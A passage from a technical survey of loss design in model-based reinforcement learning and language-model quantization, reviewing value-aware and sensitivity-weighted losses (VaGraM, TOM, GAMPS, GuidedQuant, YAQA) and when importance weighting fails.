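Stochastic models outperformed deterministic ones on the dog tasks, even though the simulator is deterministic, possibly because random predictions make it harder for the value function to exploit model errors. On the humanoid tasks, however, deterministic models with the iterative loss did best overall. The correction is therefore most useful to designers who have another reason to want a stochastic model, for example because they are building it from a language model that samples its output.

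The iterative loss generally did better than the MuZero-style loss in these tests, despite its earlier reputation for instability. Voelcker and colleagues attribute the change to current agents' use of latent states and an additional loss on state prediction.

### Adding a state-prediction loss

Early in training, the value function contains little information. If a robot is rewarded only for opening a door and has never opened one, its estimated value is close to zero everywhere. Every dynamics model then has a value-aware loss near zero, even one that predicts random states, so training on this loss cannot improve the model. A state-prediction loss can train the model before the first reward. It also keeps predictions close to states the agent has seen, where the value function has been trained.

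Many current agents therefore add a term of the form

$$\big\lVert \hat f(\phi(s), a) - \phi(s') \big\rVert^2$$

Here $\phi$ is the network that compresses observations into latent states, and $\hat f$ is the dynamics model. Training treats $\phi(s')$ as a fixed target. On its own, this term would allow the collapse that *VPFlow* documented, in which all observations map to a single latent state. The reward and value losses discourage this, because the model cannot predict different rewards from the same latent state.

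Voelcker and colleagues removed each loss in turn. Without the state-prediction loss, agents struggled on the dog tasks and failed completely on the humanoid tasks. Agents trained with only the state-prediction loss also made no progress on the humanoid tasks, so neither loss was enough on its own for those tasks.

Combining the value loss with a state-prediction loss brings back some of the mismatch. A deterministic model trained on state prediction learns the average next latent state, and the value of the average state equals the average value only if the value function is linear in the latent state. If the next latent state is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the value is its square, the average latent state is 0, which has a value of 0, but the expected value is 1. The two losses are then minimized by different predictions, and the model learns a compromise that depends on their relative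 weights.

TD-MPC2 trains on value, reward and latent-state prediction together. Wei and colleagues report that it outperformed the leading earlier methods across 104 control tasks, using the same training settings for all of them. It also differs from those methods in its planner and network design, so the result does not show how much of the gain comes from the loss.

### Training the model and the policy together

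A value-aware loss is still a surrogate because it measures errors in value, not the return the policy earns. Two methods from 2022 instead derive the model's training from the quality of the resulting behavior.

*Mismatched No More* trains the model and the policy on one objective, a lower bound on the real return. Let $R(\tau)$ be the return of a trajectory $\tau$, which must be positive, and let $P(\tau)$ and $Q(\tau)$ be its probability in reality and in the model. Then

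$$\log \mathbb{E}_{P}[R(\tau)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[\log R(\tau) + \log \frac{P(\tau)}{Q(\tau)}\right]$$

The first term on the right favors trajectories with high returns, and the second penalizes trajectories that are more likely in the model than in reality. A classifier trained to tell real steps from simulated ones estimates the ratio. The right-hand side is a lower bound on the real return for any policy and model, so the policy gains nothing by exploiting the model's errors, provided that the classifier is accurate.

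The best model for this objective usually differs from the true dynamics. Suppose an action earns 4 or 1 with equal probability, for an average of 2.5. With the true probabilities, the right-hand side is $\log 2$, which guarantees only that the average return is at least 2. With a model that gives the higher reward an 80% probability, it is $\log 2.5$, which matches the true average. Wei and colleagues report that the learned models tend to predict transitions toward high-value states. Such a model can help a policy learn faster, but it would be inaccurate as a forecast of what will happen.

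In the reviewed results, the method often outperformed a leading likelihood-based method and a model-free one by a large margin on simulated robot tasks with contact and rare rewards, such as opening a door. Its value estimates also stayed stable throughout training, which suggests that the policy was not exploiting the model.

*Optimal Model Design* instead trains the model through the value function it produces. An inner problem fits the value function to next states generated by the model. An outer problem then adjusts the model so that this value function is consistent with real recorded steps:

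$$\min_{\hat M}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')}\Big[\big(r(s,a) + \gamma V_{\hat M}(s') - Q_{\hat M}(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

Solving the inner problem gives the action values $Q_{\hat M}$ and state values $V_{\hat M}$. The method calculates how these values change with the model using the implicit function theorem, which gives the derivative of a solution without solving the problem again. These gradients replace the parameter search that Joseph and colleagues used for the cart-pole, so the method can train a neural network.

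The method outperformed likelihood training on the cart-pole and one simulated robot when the model had limited capacity or the state included irrelevant quantities. But in 2022, Voelcker and colleagues judged that Optimal Model Design and several related methods had scaling problems similar to the original value-aware loss, and had not yet performed strongly outside toy settings.

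## Reweighting the loss by downstream sensitivity

A model trained on a value-aware loss can predict states that the system never reaches, because the loss doesn't pull its predictions toward the real next state. A more cautious remedy keeps the ordinary prediction loss but multiplies each error by a *sensitivity weight*, which is larger the more that error would change the downstream result.

### Where the weights come from

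Suppose that a component's correct output is $y$, its prediction is $y + e$, and $J$ is some downstream quantity that depends on the output. For a small error $e$, a Taylor expansion gives

$$J(y+e) \approx J(y) + g \cdot e + \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^\top H e$$

Here $g$ and $H$ are the gradient and Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of $J$ at the correct output.

If $J$ is the estimated value of the next state, $g is usually nonzero, so for small errors the first-order term is larger and the squared change in value is about $(g \cdot e)^2$. If $J$ is a cost that is lowest when the output is correct, such as regret, $g$ is zero at the correct output and the leading term is the second-order term, $\tfrac12 e^\top H e$.

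Suppose a dynamics model predicts two numbers, and the value function's gradient at the real next state is (10, 0.1). The value depends strongly on the first number and barely on the second. Squaring each component of the gradient gives the two numbers weights of 100 and 0.01.

| Error | Squared error | Change in value | Weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 3) | 9 | 0.3 | 0.09 |

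The second mistake has 900 times the squared error of the first, but it changes the value less than a third as much. The weighted loss is correctly higher for the first mistake.

In a deterministic environment, a perfect prediction has zero loss whatever the loss weights are. The weights therefore change the result only when the component can't avoid some error because it is too small, misspecified or short of data, and in those cases they determine which errors it makes.

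### Weighting whole samples

The simplest scheme gives each recorded step a single weight. Lambert and colleagues tried this in their 2020 work on the cart-pole. They reasoned that a model should be most accurate along the path a good controller takes, and used the weight

$$\omega = c\, e^{-d^*}$$

where $d^*$ is the distance from the recorded step to the nearest point on an optimal trajectory and $c$ is a constant. They generated 25 million steps spread evenly over the cart-pole's states and actions, and measured each one's distance to the 200 steps of an expert attempt. From these they drew training sets of 10 to 2,500 steps, some confined to the neighborhood of the expert path and others covering nearly everything.

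Over 100 trials, the weights raised the average reward when the training set was small, but the results became more variable with larger sets. Reward fell when the training steps all lay very close to the expert path. The planner's random search pushes the system slightly off that path, and a model trained only on steps near it had no data on how to get back.

The scheme needs the optimal trajectory in advance, but an engineer who has one has already solved most of the problem. Lambert and colleagues call the scheme impractical in that situation and suggest estimating the trajectory and the weights together as the system learns.

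The current policy offers a substitute for the optimal trajectory, since it is always available. A dynamics model trains on data from many earlier policies, most of them worse than the current one. Let $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ be how often the current policy $\pi$ meets a state and action in the real environment, and $d^{\pi_b}(s,a)$ how often they occur in the recorded data. Weighting each step by the ratio

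$$w(s,a) = \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\pi_b}(s,a)}$$

turns an average over the recorded data into an average over the situations that the current policy will meet.

Suppose 90% of the recorded cart-pole steps are near upright and 10% are at steep tilts, but the current policy spends 40% of its time at steep tilts. The weights are 0.67 for upright steps and 4 for tilted ones.

| | Error near upright | Error at steep tilts | Average on recorded data | Weighted average |
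|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| Model 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.32 |

Ordinary training prefers Model 1. The weighted loss prefers Model 2, which really is the more accurate one for this policy.

Wei and colleagues review four methods of this kind. Policy-adapted Dynamics Model Learning (PDML) is based on the observation that a model trained equally on all data makes larger errors on the most recent data than on the rest. It stores every past policy, estimates how much each differs from the current one, and gives less weight to data from policies that differ more.

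Transition Occupancy Matching (TOM) derives its weights from a lower bound on the logarithm of the return. The bound is tighter when the model and the real system produce similar transitions under the current policy, so TOM weights whole transitions, including the next state:

$$w(s,a,s') = \frac{d^{\pi}_{*}(s,a,s')}{d^{\pi_b}(s,a,s')}$$

The numerator is how often the transition would occur under the current policy in the model that best matches reality. TOM estimates the ratio from recorded data using a classifier and an auxiliary value function, so it need not rerun the policy after every change to the model. On simulated robots, it learned from less experience than PDML and reached higher final returns. It also beat MBPO, a leading method by Janner and colleagues that fits its model by likelihood and trains the policy on short simulated runs.

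Alternating Model and Policy Learning (AMPL) is for *offline* reinforcement learning, in which the system learns only from a fixed set of recordings. It weights the loss by the ratio $w(s,a)$ given above and also penalizes the policy for going where a classifier can tell the model's steps from real ones. AMPL outperformed several leading offline methods on most tasks of a standard benchmark, and the weights were crucial to that result.

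Gradient-Aware Model-based Policy Search (GAMPS) comes closer to measuring sensitivity. It weights the step at time $t$ by

$$\gamma^t \prod_{m=0}^{t} \frac{\pi(a_m \mid s_m)}{\pi_b(a_m \mid s_m)} \; \sum_{l=0}^{t} \big\lVert \nabla \log \pi(a_l \mid s_l) \big\rVert$$

The product is how much more likely the current policy is than the old one to take the recorded actions. The sum measures how much changing the policy's parameters would change the probabilities of those actions. Where changing the parameters can't affect those probabilities, a better model can't improve the policy, and the weight is small.

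In a small grid world, GAMPS accurately estimated the direction of improvement even when its model received only the action as input, not the state. On two simulated robots, it reached higher final returns than likelihood training and two model-free methods.

PDML, TOM and AMPL correct for where the data lie but don't account for how much an error there matters. If a robot spends most of its time under the current policy moving through open air, these methods give most of the weight to open air, where errors are harmless. All four methods are also limited to one weight per step. In the example with the gradient (10, 0.1), a larger weight on the step scales up the loss on both coordinates equally, so training still focuses mostly on the second.

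Voelcker and colleagues tested a cruder weighting that divides each sample's squared error by the value of the state, and it could not solve even the simple pendulum task.

### Weighting each coordinate by the value gradient

In the same 2022 work, Voelcker and colleagues proposed a loss that gives every coordinate of every sample its own weight. They call it the Value-Gradient weighted Model loss, or VaGraM. It starts from the value-aware loss and replaces the value function by its first-order expansion around the real next state $s'$. If the model $f$ predicts a single state, the loss for one step becomes

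$$\big(\nabla V(s') \cdot (f(s,a) - s')\big)^2$$

This expression uses the value function only at $s'$, where it has training data. In the earlier pendulum example, the value-aware loss was zero for a predicted speed of 40 when the real speed was 2. If the value function's slope at a speed of 2 is 0.5, the new loss for that prediction is $(0.5 \times 38)^2 = 361$.

With more than one coordinate, the expression can be zero even when the error is large. For the gradient (10, 0.1), the error (0.3, −30) gives $10 \times 0.3 - 0.1 \times 30 = 0$. The model has missed the second coordinate by 30, but the effects of the two coordinate errors cancel in the linear approximation. Every error at right angles to the gradient has zero loss, however large it is, even though the approximation is not valid far from $s'$.

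Voelcker and colleagues close the hole with the inequality $(x_1 + \dots + x_n)^2 \le n(x_1^2 + \dots + x_n^2)$. It replaces the squared sum by a sum of squares:

$$n \sum_{j=1}^{n} \left(\frac{\partial V}{\partial s_j}(s')\right)^2 \big(f_j(s,a) - s'_j\big)^2$$

For the error (0.3, −30) this is $2 \times (3^2 + 3^2) = 36$. The factor $n$ is the same for every error, so we can drop it in training, which leaves squared error with one weight per coordinate. If no component of the gradient is zero, the loss has its only minimum at the real next state.

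This *diagonal* form also penalizes small errors whose effects on value cancel, and its weights depend on the engineer's choice of coordinates. Voelcker and colleagues tried keeping the exact form and adding a distance penalty based on a bound on the second-order term. This did worse because the size of that term is hard to estimate, and either the exact form or the penalty usually dominated the other.

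The derivation assumes that the model's errors and the randomness of the environment are both small. The reweighting adds little computation because, as Voelcker and colleagues point out, training needs only one extra backward pass through the value network.

### What VaGraM gained on the Hopper

The main test used the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that is rewarded for hopping forward. Voelcker and colleagues took MBPO and replaced only its model loss. The standard model is an ensemble of seven networks, each with four layers of 200 units. They made the problem harder, first by shrinking the networks to as little as two layers of 64 units, then by adding *distractors* to the state. Distractors are extra numbers, unrelated to the robot, that changed in jumpy, nonlinear ways.

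| Setting | Likelihood training | VaGraM |
|---|---|---|
| Full-size networks | Full performance | Full performance |
| Two layers of 64 units | Could not keep the robot stable even briefly | Almost full performance |
| 5 distractors | Close to full performance | Close to full performance |
| 15 distractors | No better than random actions | Stable, with some forward motion |
| 20 distractors | Failed | Failed |

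Each condition had 16 runs. The results fit the theory, since the weights made no difference when the network could model everything and a large difference when it couldn't. With 20 distractors, there was too little data for the value function to learn which coordinates were relevant, so its gradient gave poor weights.

The VaGraM models also predicted a single state, while the likelihood models predicted a probability distribution, and this difference may explain part of the gain with small networks. Single-state models that Voelcker and colleagues trained on plain squared error did better than the likelihood models in the small-network test, though they were less stable and still earned less reward than VaGraM. With many distractors, they earned almost no reward, so the weights are the more likely explanation for the distractor result.

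VaGraM has shown no advantage on other robots. The group first reported that it beat MBPO on the four-legged Ant, but later found a bug in the code for those experiments. In the corrected runs, VaGraM matched MBPO on the half-cheetah and a two-legged walker but was unstable on the Ant, where the value function's gradient varied enormously between data points. Normalizing the value network fixed the instability but lowered performance on the other two robots. TOM's developers also compared it with VaGraM, and Wei and colleagues report that TOM did significantly better in all but one environment.

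Even on the Hopper, training needed two safeguards. Voelcker and colleagues capped the gradients at the 95th percentile of their length, because a few very large ones could destabilize the model. They also mixed real steps into the value function's training data. Otherwise the model and the value function would depend on each other, with nothing to correct either early in training. They gave the likelihood baseline the same mixture, so the mixture doesn't account for the difference between the methods.

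### Learning the weights from solver runs

For a predictor that feeds an optimization problem, the derivatives are no help. Regret is flat around the true costs, so its gradient and Hessian there are both usually zero. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-Focused Learning without Differentiable Optimization*, fit the weights to larger errors instead. Their *locally optimized decision losses* work in three steps:

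1. For each training example, add random noise to the true values to get many slightly wrong predictions.
2. Run the solver on each of these predictions and record the real cost of its decision.
3. Fit a simple loss, such as a squared error with one weight per predicted quantity, to the recorded costs. Then train the predictor on that loss, without the solver.

In the earlier example, the driver's Route A takes 20 minutes and Route B takes 22. This version adds a Route C that takes 40. With noise added to each time, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, the driver picks Route B instead of Route A in 24% of the samples and practically never picks Route C. A weighted squared error fitted to the regret gives Routes A and B weights of 0.040 each and Route C a weight of 0.013. Route C's weight isn't zero because the fit has no constant term, so it spreads some of the average regret over every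 error. Training with these weights will therefore prioritize accuracy on Routes A and B, between which the choice is close.

Shah and colleagues compared several forms of the fitted loss. One has a weight per quantity. Another, called quadratic, also has terms for pairs of errors, like the full Hessian in the Taylor expansion. *Directed* versions use different weights for overestimates and underestimates. The three test problems were picking the best of 50 resources with a straight-line predictor of a cubic relationship, choosing two of five websites to advertise on, and dividing money among 50 stocks. A score of 0 is as good as random predictions and 1 is the best possible:

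| Training loss | Resources | Advertising | Stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | −0.95 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| One weight per quantity | −0.93 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| One weight per quantity, directed | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Quadratic | −0.75 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Quadratic, directed | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| Decision-focused learning | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.35 |

Plain weights, the counterpart of VaGraM's diagonal form, hardly helped. Their improvement on advertising was smaller than the variation between runs, and they gave no improvement on resources or stocks.

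On the resource problem, the diagonal loss didn't account for the direction of errors. Overestimating the best resource does no harm, but underestimating it can keep it from being chosen. On the advertising problem, the loss didn't account for how errors combine. A website's worth depends on the sum of its predicted click rates over ten users, and the predictor computes all ten from the same information, so its errors tend to go in the same direction. Ten errors of +0.01 shift the sum by 0.1, while five of +0.01 and five of −0.01 leave it unchanged. A diagonal loss that weights the ten users equally gives both cases the same score.

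The solver runs can require a lot of computation, and the timing tests used 5,000 samples per example. But the runs are independent, so a cluster can do them all at once. On the advertising problem, with more than 20 processor cores, the whole procedure took less time than decision-focused learning. Designers can also reuse the fitted losses for any number of predictors.

A close fit on the samples is not enough to choose between losses, because the samples lie around the true values and may not cover a trained predictor's outputs. On the advertising problem, all the forms matched the real decision loss about equally well on the samples, with average errors between 0.009 and 0.011, but the predictors trained with them scored from 0.50 to 0.92. On those predictors' actual outputs, the average errors ranged from 0.009 to 0.056, and the forms with smaller errors gave better decisions.

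### Weighting errors in compressed networks

Large language models take up so much memory that engineers often *quantize* them, storing each of the network's parameters in 2 to 4 bits instead of 16. With 2 bits, a parameter can take only four values, and the engineer has to choose which value each one gets. Testing every choice on the whole model is out of the question. Standard methods such as GPTQ therefore treat each layer as a separate component, and pick the values that change the layer's output least:

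$$\sum_{i,j} \big(Z_{ij} - \hat Z_{ij}\big)^2$$

$Z_{ij}$ is the layer's $j$-th output for the $i$-th word of some sample text, and $\hat Z_{ij}$ is the same output after quantization. The downstream goal is a compressed model that predicts text as well as the original, but this surrogate leaves out how later layers use each output.

Kim, El Halabi and colleagues (2025), in *GuidedQuant*, multiply each error by the gradient of the whole model's loss $\ell$:

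$$\sum_{i,j} \left(\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial Z_{ij}}\big(Z_{ij} - \hat Z_{ij}\big)\right)^2$$

This is VaGraM's formula with a layer's outputs in place of the state's coordinates and the model's loss in place of the value function. One pass over the sample text gives all the gradients.

The gradients also carry information about curvature. Suppose a model predicts a 70% chance that the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes". The gradient of its logistic loss with respect to its score is −0.3 if the answer is yes and 0.7 if it is no. If "yes" really comes up 70% of the time, the average gradient is zero, and the average squared gradient is $0.7 \times 0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.49 = 0.21$. The second derivative of the loss is $0.7 \times 0.3$, which is also 0.21. The general version of this quantity is the *Fisher information matrix*. Averages of squared gradients can therefore be used in place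 of a Hessian that is too large to compute.

Kim and colleagues use this to show that their weighted error, summed over all layers, is a second-order approximation to the rise in the model's loss. The approximation keeps interactions between parameters that feed the same output and drops those between different outputs or layers. An exact version would need a separate matrix for every output, so they divide the outputs into a few groups and average the matrices within each group.

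They measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. For Llama-2-7B, which scores 5.12 before compression, the results on a standard text collection were:

| Bits per parameter | Unweighted layer error | One weight per parameter (SqueezeLLM) | GuidedQuant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.31 | 39.58 | 8.83 |
| 3 | 5.89 | 5.74 | 5.57 |
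| 4 | 5.26 | 5.23 | 5.21 |

The first and last columns use the same search algorithm, so the difference between them comes only from the weights. Weighting helps a great deal at 2 bits and hardly at all at 4 bits, where there is little error left to redistribute.

SqueezeLLM, an earlier method, weights the error in each parameter by that parameter's sensitivity and ignores interactions between parameters. At 2 bits, it did worse than weighting all errors equally. A difference in search method may explain some of this, but the result resembles the one on the advertising problem. When many errors combine into one output, their effect depends on whether they add up or cancel.

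GuidedQuant helped less with a larger model or a better quantizer. At 2 bits, it lowered the perplexity of the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 from 5.23 to 5.04. With QTIP, which rounds groups of parameters together, it lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's perplexity from 6.82 to 6.11.

### Using the curvature of the whole model

Tseng, Sun and De Sa (2025) argue in *Model-Preserving Adaptive Rounding* that GuidedQuant's approximation is accurate only for a model trained until its loss stops falling, which language models almost never are. Their method, YAQA, uses the KL divergence between the predictions of the original and compressed models. This divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two models are identical, so the first-order term in its Taylor expansion around the original model vanishes however that model was trained.

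For a layer with $m$ outputs and $n$ inputs, the Hessian has $(mn)^2$ entries, or about 280 trillion if both are 4,096. YAQA approximates it by a product of two smaller matrices,

$$H \approx H_O \otimes H_I$$

with 34 million entries between them. $H_I$ describes how errors interact across the layer's inputs, and $H_O$ how they interact across its outputs. Ordinary layer error is the special case in which $H_O$ treats all outputs alike. Tseng and colleagues proved a bound on the second-order error of the whole model, which tightens as the approximation points more nearly in the same direction as the true Hessian. They call it the first such end-to-end bound for a quantization method.

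They compared YAQA with GuidedQuant and with LDLQ, which is equivalent to GPTQ and uses unweighted layer error. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with accuracy averaged over standard question-answering tests:

| Bits | Method | KL divergence | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Original model | 0 | 6.50 | 69.8% |
| 2 | Unweighted | 0.356 | 9.39 | 62.5% |
| | GuidedQuant | 0.317 | 9.03 | 63.1% |
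| | YAQA | 0.241 | 8.39 | 64.3% |
| 3 | Unweighted | 0.069 | 7.05 | 69.3% |
| | GuidedQuant | 0.062 | 6.98 | 68.5% |
| | YAQA | 0.044 | 6.85 | 69.3% |
| 4 | Unweighted | 0.019 | 6.63 | 69.4% |
| | GuidedQuant | 0.018 | 6.65 | 69.1% |
| | YAQA | 0.013 | 6.61 | 69.8% |

YAQA lowered the KL divergence by about a third at every size, but at 3 bits accuracy did not change. KL divergence is itself a surrogate. For example, a version of Gemma 3 12B that Google retrained for low precision had a higher KL divergence from the original than YAQA's version did, yet it was slightly more accurate than the original. Tseng and colleagues argue that KL divergence is still the better measure of fidelity, because most uses of a language model sample from its whole range of predictions.

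Many engineers adjust the remaining parameters after quantizing part of the model, which also repairs some of the damage. With this step, the divergence at 2 bits was 0.185 for unweighted error and 0.147 for YAQA, so weighting the error still helped, but less than it did without the adjustment.

Estimating the two matrices takes about 30 GPU-hours for a model with 10 billion parameters, or as little as one GPU-hour with a smaller sample of text. The finished model runs no slower. Rounding with two matrices was also slow for large layers until *FastKron* (Birnick and Saab, 2026) introduced a faster procedure that gives identical results. It cut the time for a square layer with 12,288 inputs from 114 seconds to 0.7.

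*A Unified Hessian-Guided Framework for Post-Training Quantization* (Toftrup, Federici et al., 2026) extends the weights to cover errors from rounding the numbers that pass between layers, as well as the parameters. In a small Llama model with both stored in 4 bits, the unweighted layer error correlated only weakly with the change in the model's predictions. Weighting the output errors by curvature gave a stronger correlation. Weights designed for parameter errors alone did not capture the errors from rounding the numbers passed between layers.

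*REAL-Q* (2026) criticizes GuidedQuant's grouping for discarding the interactions between outputs. *QUASAR* (2026) applies curvature weights while the network is training with quantized parameters, instead of once at the end. But the expansion assumes small errors. *Understanding Quantization-Aware Training* (Li, Ma and Cui, 2026) shows that when the permitted values lie far apart, even a curvature-weighted loss can select a poor model when a good one is nearby.

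### The schemes compared

The studies measured success in different ways, so the gains in this table can't be ranked against one another.

| Scheme | What the weights apply to | Where the weights come from | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and colleagues | Recorded steps | Distance from a known optimal trajectory | Higher cart-pole reward with small datasets |
| TOM | Recorded transitions | How often the current policy would produce them | Higher final returns than MBPO and PDML on simulated robots |
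| AMPL | Recorded steps | How often the current policy would reach them | Better than several leading offline methods on most benchmark tasks |
| GAMPS | Recorded steps | Effect on the policy gradient | Higher final returns than likelihood training on two simulated robots |
| VaGraM | Coordinates of the state | Slope of the value function | Almost full Hopper performance with networks too small for likelihood training; none at full size |
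| Shah and colleagues, one weight per quantity | Predicted quantities | Solver runs near the true values | Advertising score from 0.48 to 0.58; none on the other two problems |
| Shah and colleagues, directed quadratic | Pairs of predicted quantities | Solver runs near the true values | Scores from −0.95 to 0.96, 0.48 to 0.91 and 0.32 to 0.33 |
| GuidedQuant | Outputs of a layer | Gradient of the whole model's loss | Perplexity from 23.31 to 8.83 at 2 bits and 5.26 to 5.21 at 4 bits |
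| YAQA | Pairs of parameters in a layer | Curvature of the KL divergence from the original model | KL divergence about a third lower; accuracy from 62.5% to 64.3% at 2 bits and unchanged at 3 |

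## Where reweighting fails and what is used instead

Sensitivity weights have helped most when the component could not avoid errors, as with small networks, distracting inputs and 2-bit compression. In other cases they often do little, and wrong or very uneven weights can do harm. Engineers then change the data or the downstream optimizer instead of the loss.

### Models that can fit everything

A network with enough parameters may fit every training example, so it doesn't have to accept errors on some examples to avoid errors on others. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested what weights do in that case by training networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 photographs of each, with one class given up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labeled as dogs,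 but after 1,000 passes through the data, no clear relationship remained. On an average test image, 82% of the differently weighted models gave the same label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point.

The form of the logistic loss explains this. At a large margin $m$ the loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and a weight $w$ turns it into

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \log w)}$$

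A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as lowering the margin by 5.5. Once training has pushed the margins into the hundreds, a shift of 5.5 hardly matters. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that a linear classifier that can separate the training data ends up with the same boundary whatever the weights are.

Squared error, a common loss for dynamics models, has the same problem. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, give a short argument for linear models. Gradient descent changes the parameters only by adding multiples of the training inputs. If those inputs are linearly independent, gradient descent can reach only one setting that fits every example, so training ends there however the examples are weighted. The model will still make errors on new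 inputs, but the weights don't affect which ones. They extend the result to very wide neural networks. They also prove that regularization restores the effect of the weights only if it is strong enough to make the model fit its training data noticeably worse.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the failure of reweighting to the loss function rather than the size of the model. They replaced the exponential tail of the loss with one that falls like $1/m^\alpha$, where $m$ is the margin. With $\alpha = 1$, a weight of 256 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 256, however large the margin grows. On two image datasets, the new loss consistently beat weighted cross-entropy, by as much as 9% in test accuracy. The change works for classifiers but does not help with squared error, whose gradient is zero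 once the model fits an example exactly.

A simpler option is to keep the weights and stop training early. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a network on images of four digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the other two. Under the ordinary loss, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 but could not tell the two rare ones apart until step 183. With the weighted loss, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, weighted and unweighted training reach the same final solution, and the weights change only the order in which the network learns.

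Many training runs stop early. Byrd and Lipton found that a language model needed more than 100 passes through its data before the effect of extreme weights settled, while engineers typically fine-tune that model for three or four. L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, also preserved some of the effect. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same two patterns. But the strength of the weighting then depends on both the weights and the stopping time or penalty, and nobody has a principled rule for setting them together.

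Some large models never come close to fitting their data, and reweighting can still have a large effect on them. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens (pieces of words), with seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics. Doubling the weight of the mathematics loss, with the data unchanged, raised the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 27.67 to 38.59, and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 31.40 to 32.27. With only one run per setting, the small MMLU gain may be noise, but the GSM8K gain is large. These weights apply to whole subjects and do not come from downstream sensitivity.

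### Weights from an unfinished value function

VaGraM takes its loss weights from a value network, and methods such as TOM take theirs from the current policy. Both the network and the policy are learned, so the weights are close to arbitrary early in training. The model then uses its capacity to fit the wrong quantities, and the policy trained in this model collects the next batch of data.

For VaGraM, Voelcker and colleagues mixed real steps into the value network's training data, which limits this problem. They began with only real steps and raised the share of simulated steps to 95% over the first 40,000 real steps. This did not lower the returns of the likelihood-based method they compared against.

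The weights can also become outdated. Modhe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) point out in *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that many model-based systems update the dynamics model many times without updating the value network, which then describes an older model. They refitted the value network after every 5 or 20 model updates, using simulated steps and no extra real data. They tested value-aware losses instead of weights, but both depend on the value network.

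With SLBO, a model-based method, refreshing the value network improved results on every task except two of the easiest. Without refreshing, the value-aware loss mostly did no better than likelihood training. With MBPO, even the refreshed version at best came close to likelihood training, on five tasks, and it got very little reward on the Ant and the half-cheetah. A stale value network is therefore only one cause of the problem.

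### Errors that small weights leave free

Suppose again that a model predicts two numbers, with weights of 100 and 0.01. If the error in each number contributes 0.01 to the weighted loss, the first number is off by 0.01 and the second by 1. If the second weight falls to 0.000001, the second number can be off by 100 at the same loss.

This does no harm while the value doesn't depend on the second number, but that can change when the policy changes. If a robot has never opened a door, the value doesn't depend on the door's angle, so the weighted loss barely trains the model to predict how doors move. When the robot first earns a reward for opening one, its planner starts to rely on those poorly trained predictions. Some of them will be too optimistic, and the planner will favor actions based on them.

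Voelcker and colleagues acknowledge that VaGraM ignores a coordinate wherever the value function's slope is exactly zero, but say this rarely happens for more than a few points. That covers only exact zeros, and slopes close to zero are common by design because the method relies on them to ignore distractors. Lambert and colleagues found related evidence in their cart-pole experiments, where models trained only on steps very close to the expert path controlled the pole worse.

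An engineer can keep the weights from getting too small by adding a constant to each. Adding 1 to both weights in the example reduces their ratio from 10,000 to 100, which keeps the second number from drifting far. However, some capacity then goes back to quantities that may never matter.

### Fewer effective samples

Uneven weights also waste data. A standard measure of the waste is the *effective sample size*,

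$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

It is the number of equally weighted samples whose average would be as noisy as the weighted average, provided that all samples are independent and equally noisy. Suppose 10 of 1,000 samples have a weight of 1 and the other 990 have a smaller one:

| Weight of the other 990 samples | Effective sample size | Share of total weight on the 10 |
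|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 12 | 91% |
| 0.032 (the square root of 0.001) | 155 | 24% |
| 0.1 | 597 | 9% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1% |

In the first row, the weighted average is about nine times as noisy as an unweighted one. Softer weights recover most of the data but give the 990 low-weight samples more influence again. The count can understate how much data a neural network can use, because the network may learn features from the low-weight samples that also help with the other 10.

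In *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error for "importance-weighted" estimators in the overparameterized regime*, Lai and Muthukumar (2024) found a similar trade-off in theory. For a kind of classifier that fits its training data exactly but still responds to weights, the size of the weights controls a trade-off between worst-case and average accuracy. Zhao and Thrampoulidis note that, in practice, several earlier studies of rare classes settled on the square root of the standard weights.

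The waste is worst when a method multiplies weights along a trajectory, as GAMPS does. If each step contributes a factor of 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, it cuts the effective sample size by a fifth. After 20 steps, 1,000 trajectories have an effective sample size of about 12.

Wei and colleagues review a method meant to avoid this, called Discriminator Augmented Model-Based RL. It multiplies the return of each simulated trajectory by the ratio of the trajectory's real probability to its probability under the model. It also trains the model to generate trajectories in proportion to their real probability times their return. If training succeeded perfectly, the weighted return would be the same for every trajectory, and the estimate would have no noise. The method beat ordinary likelihood training in simulated driving tasks.

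### Jumps that a slope cannot predict

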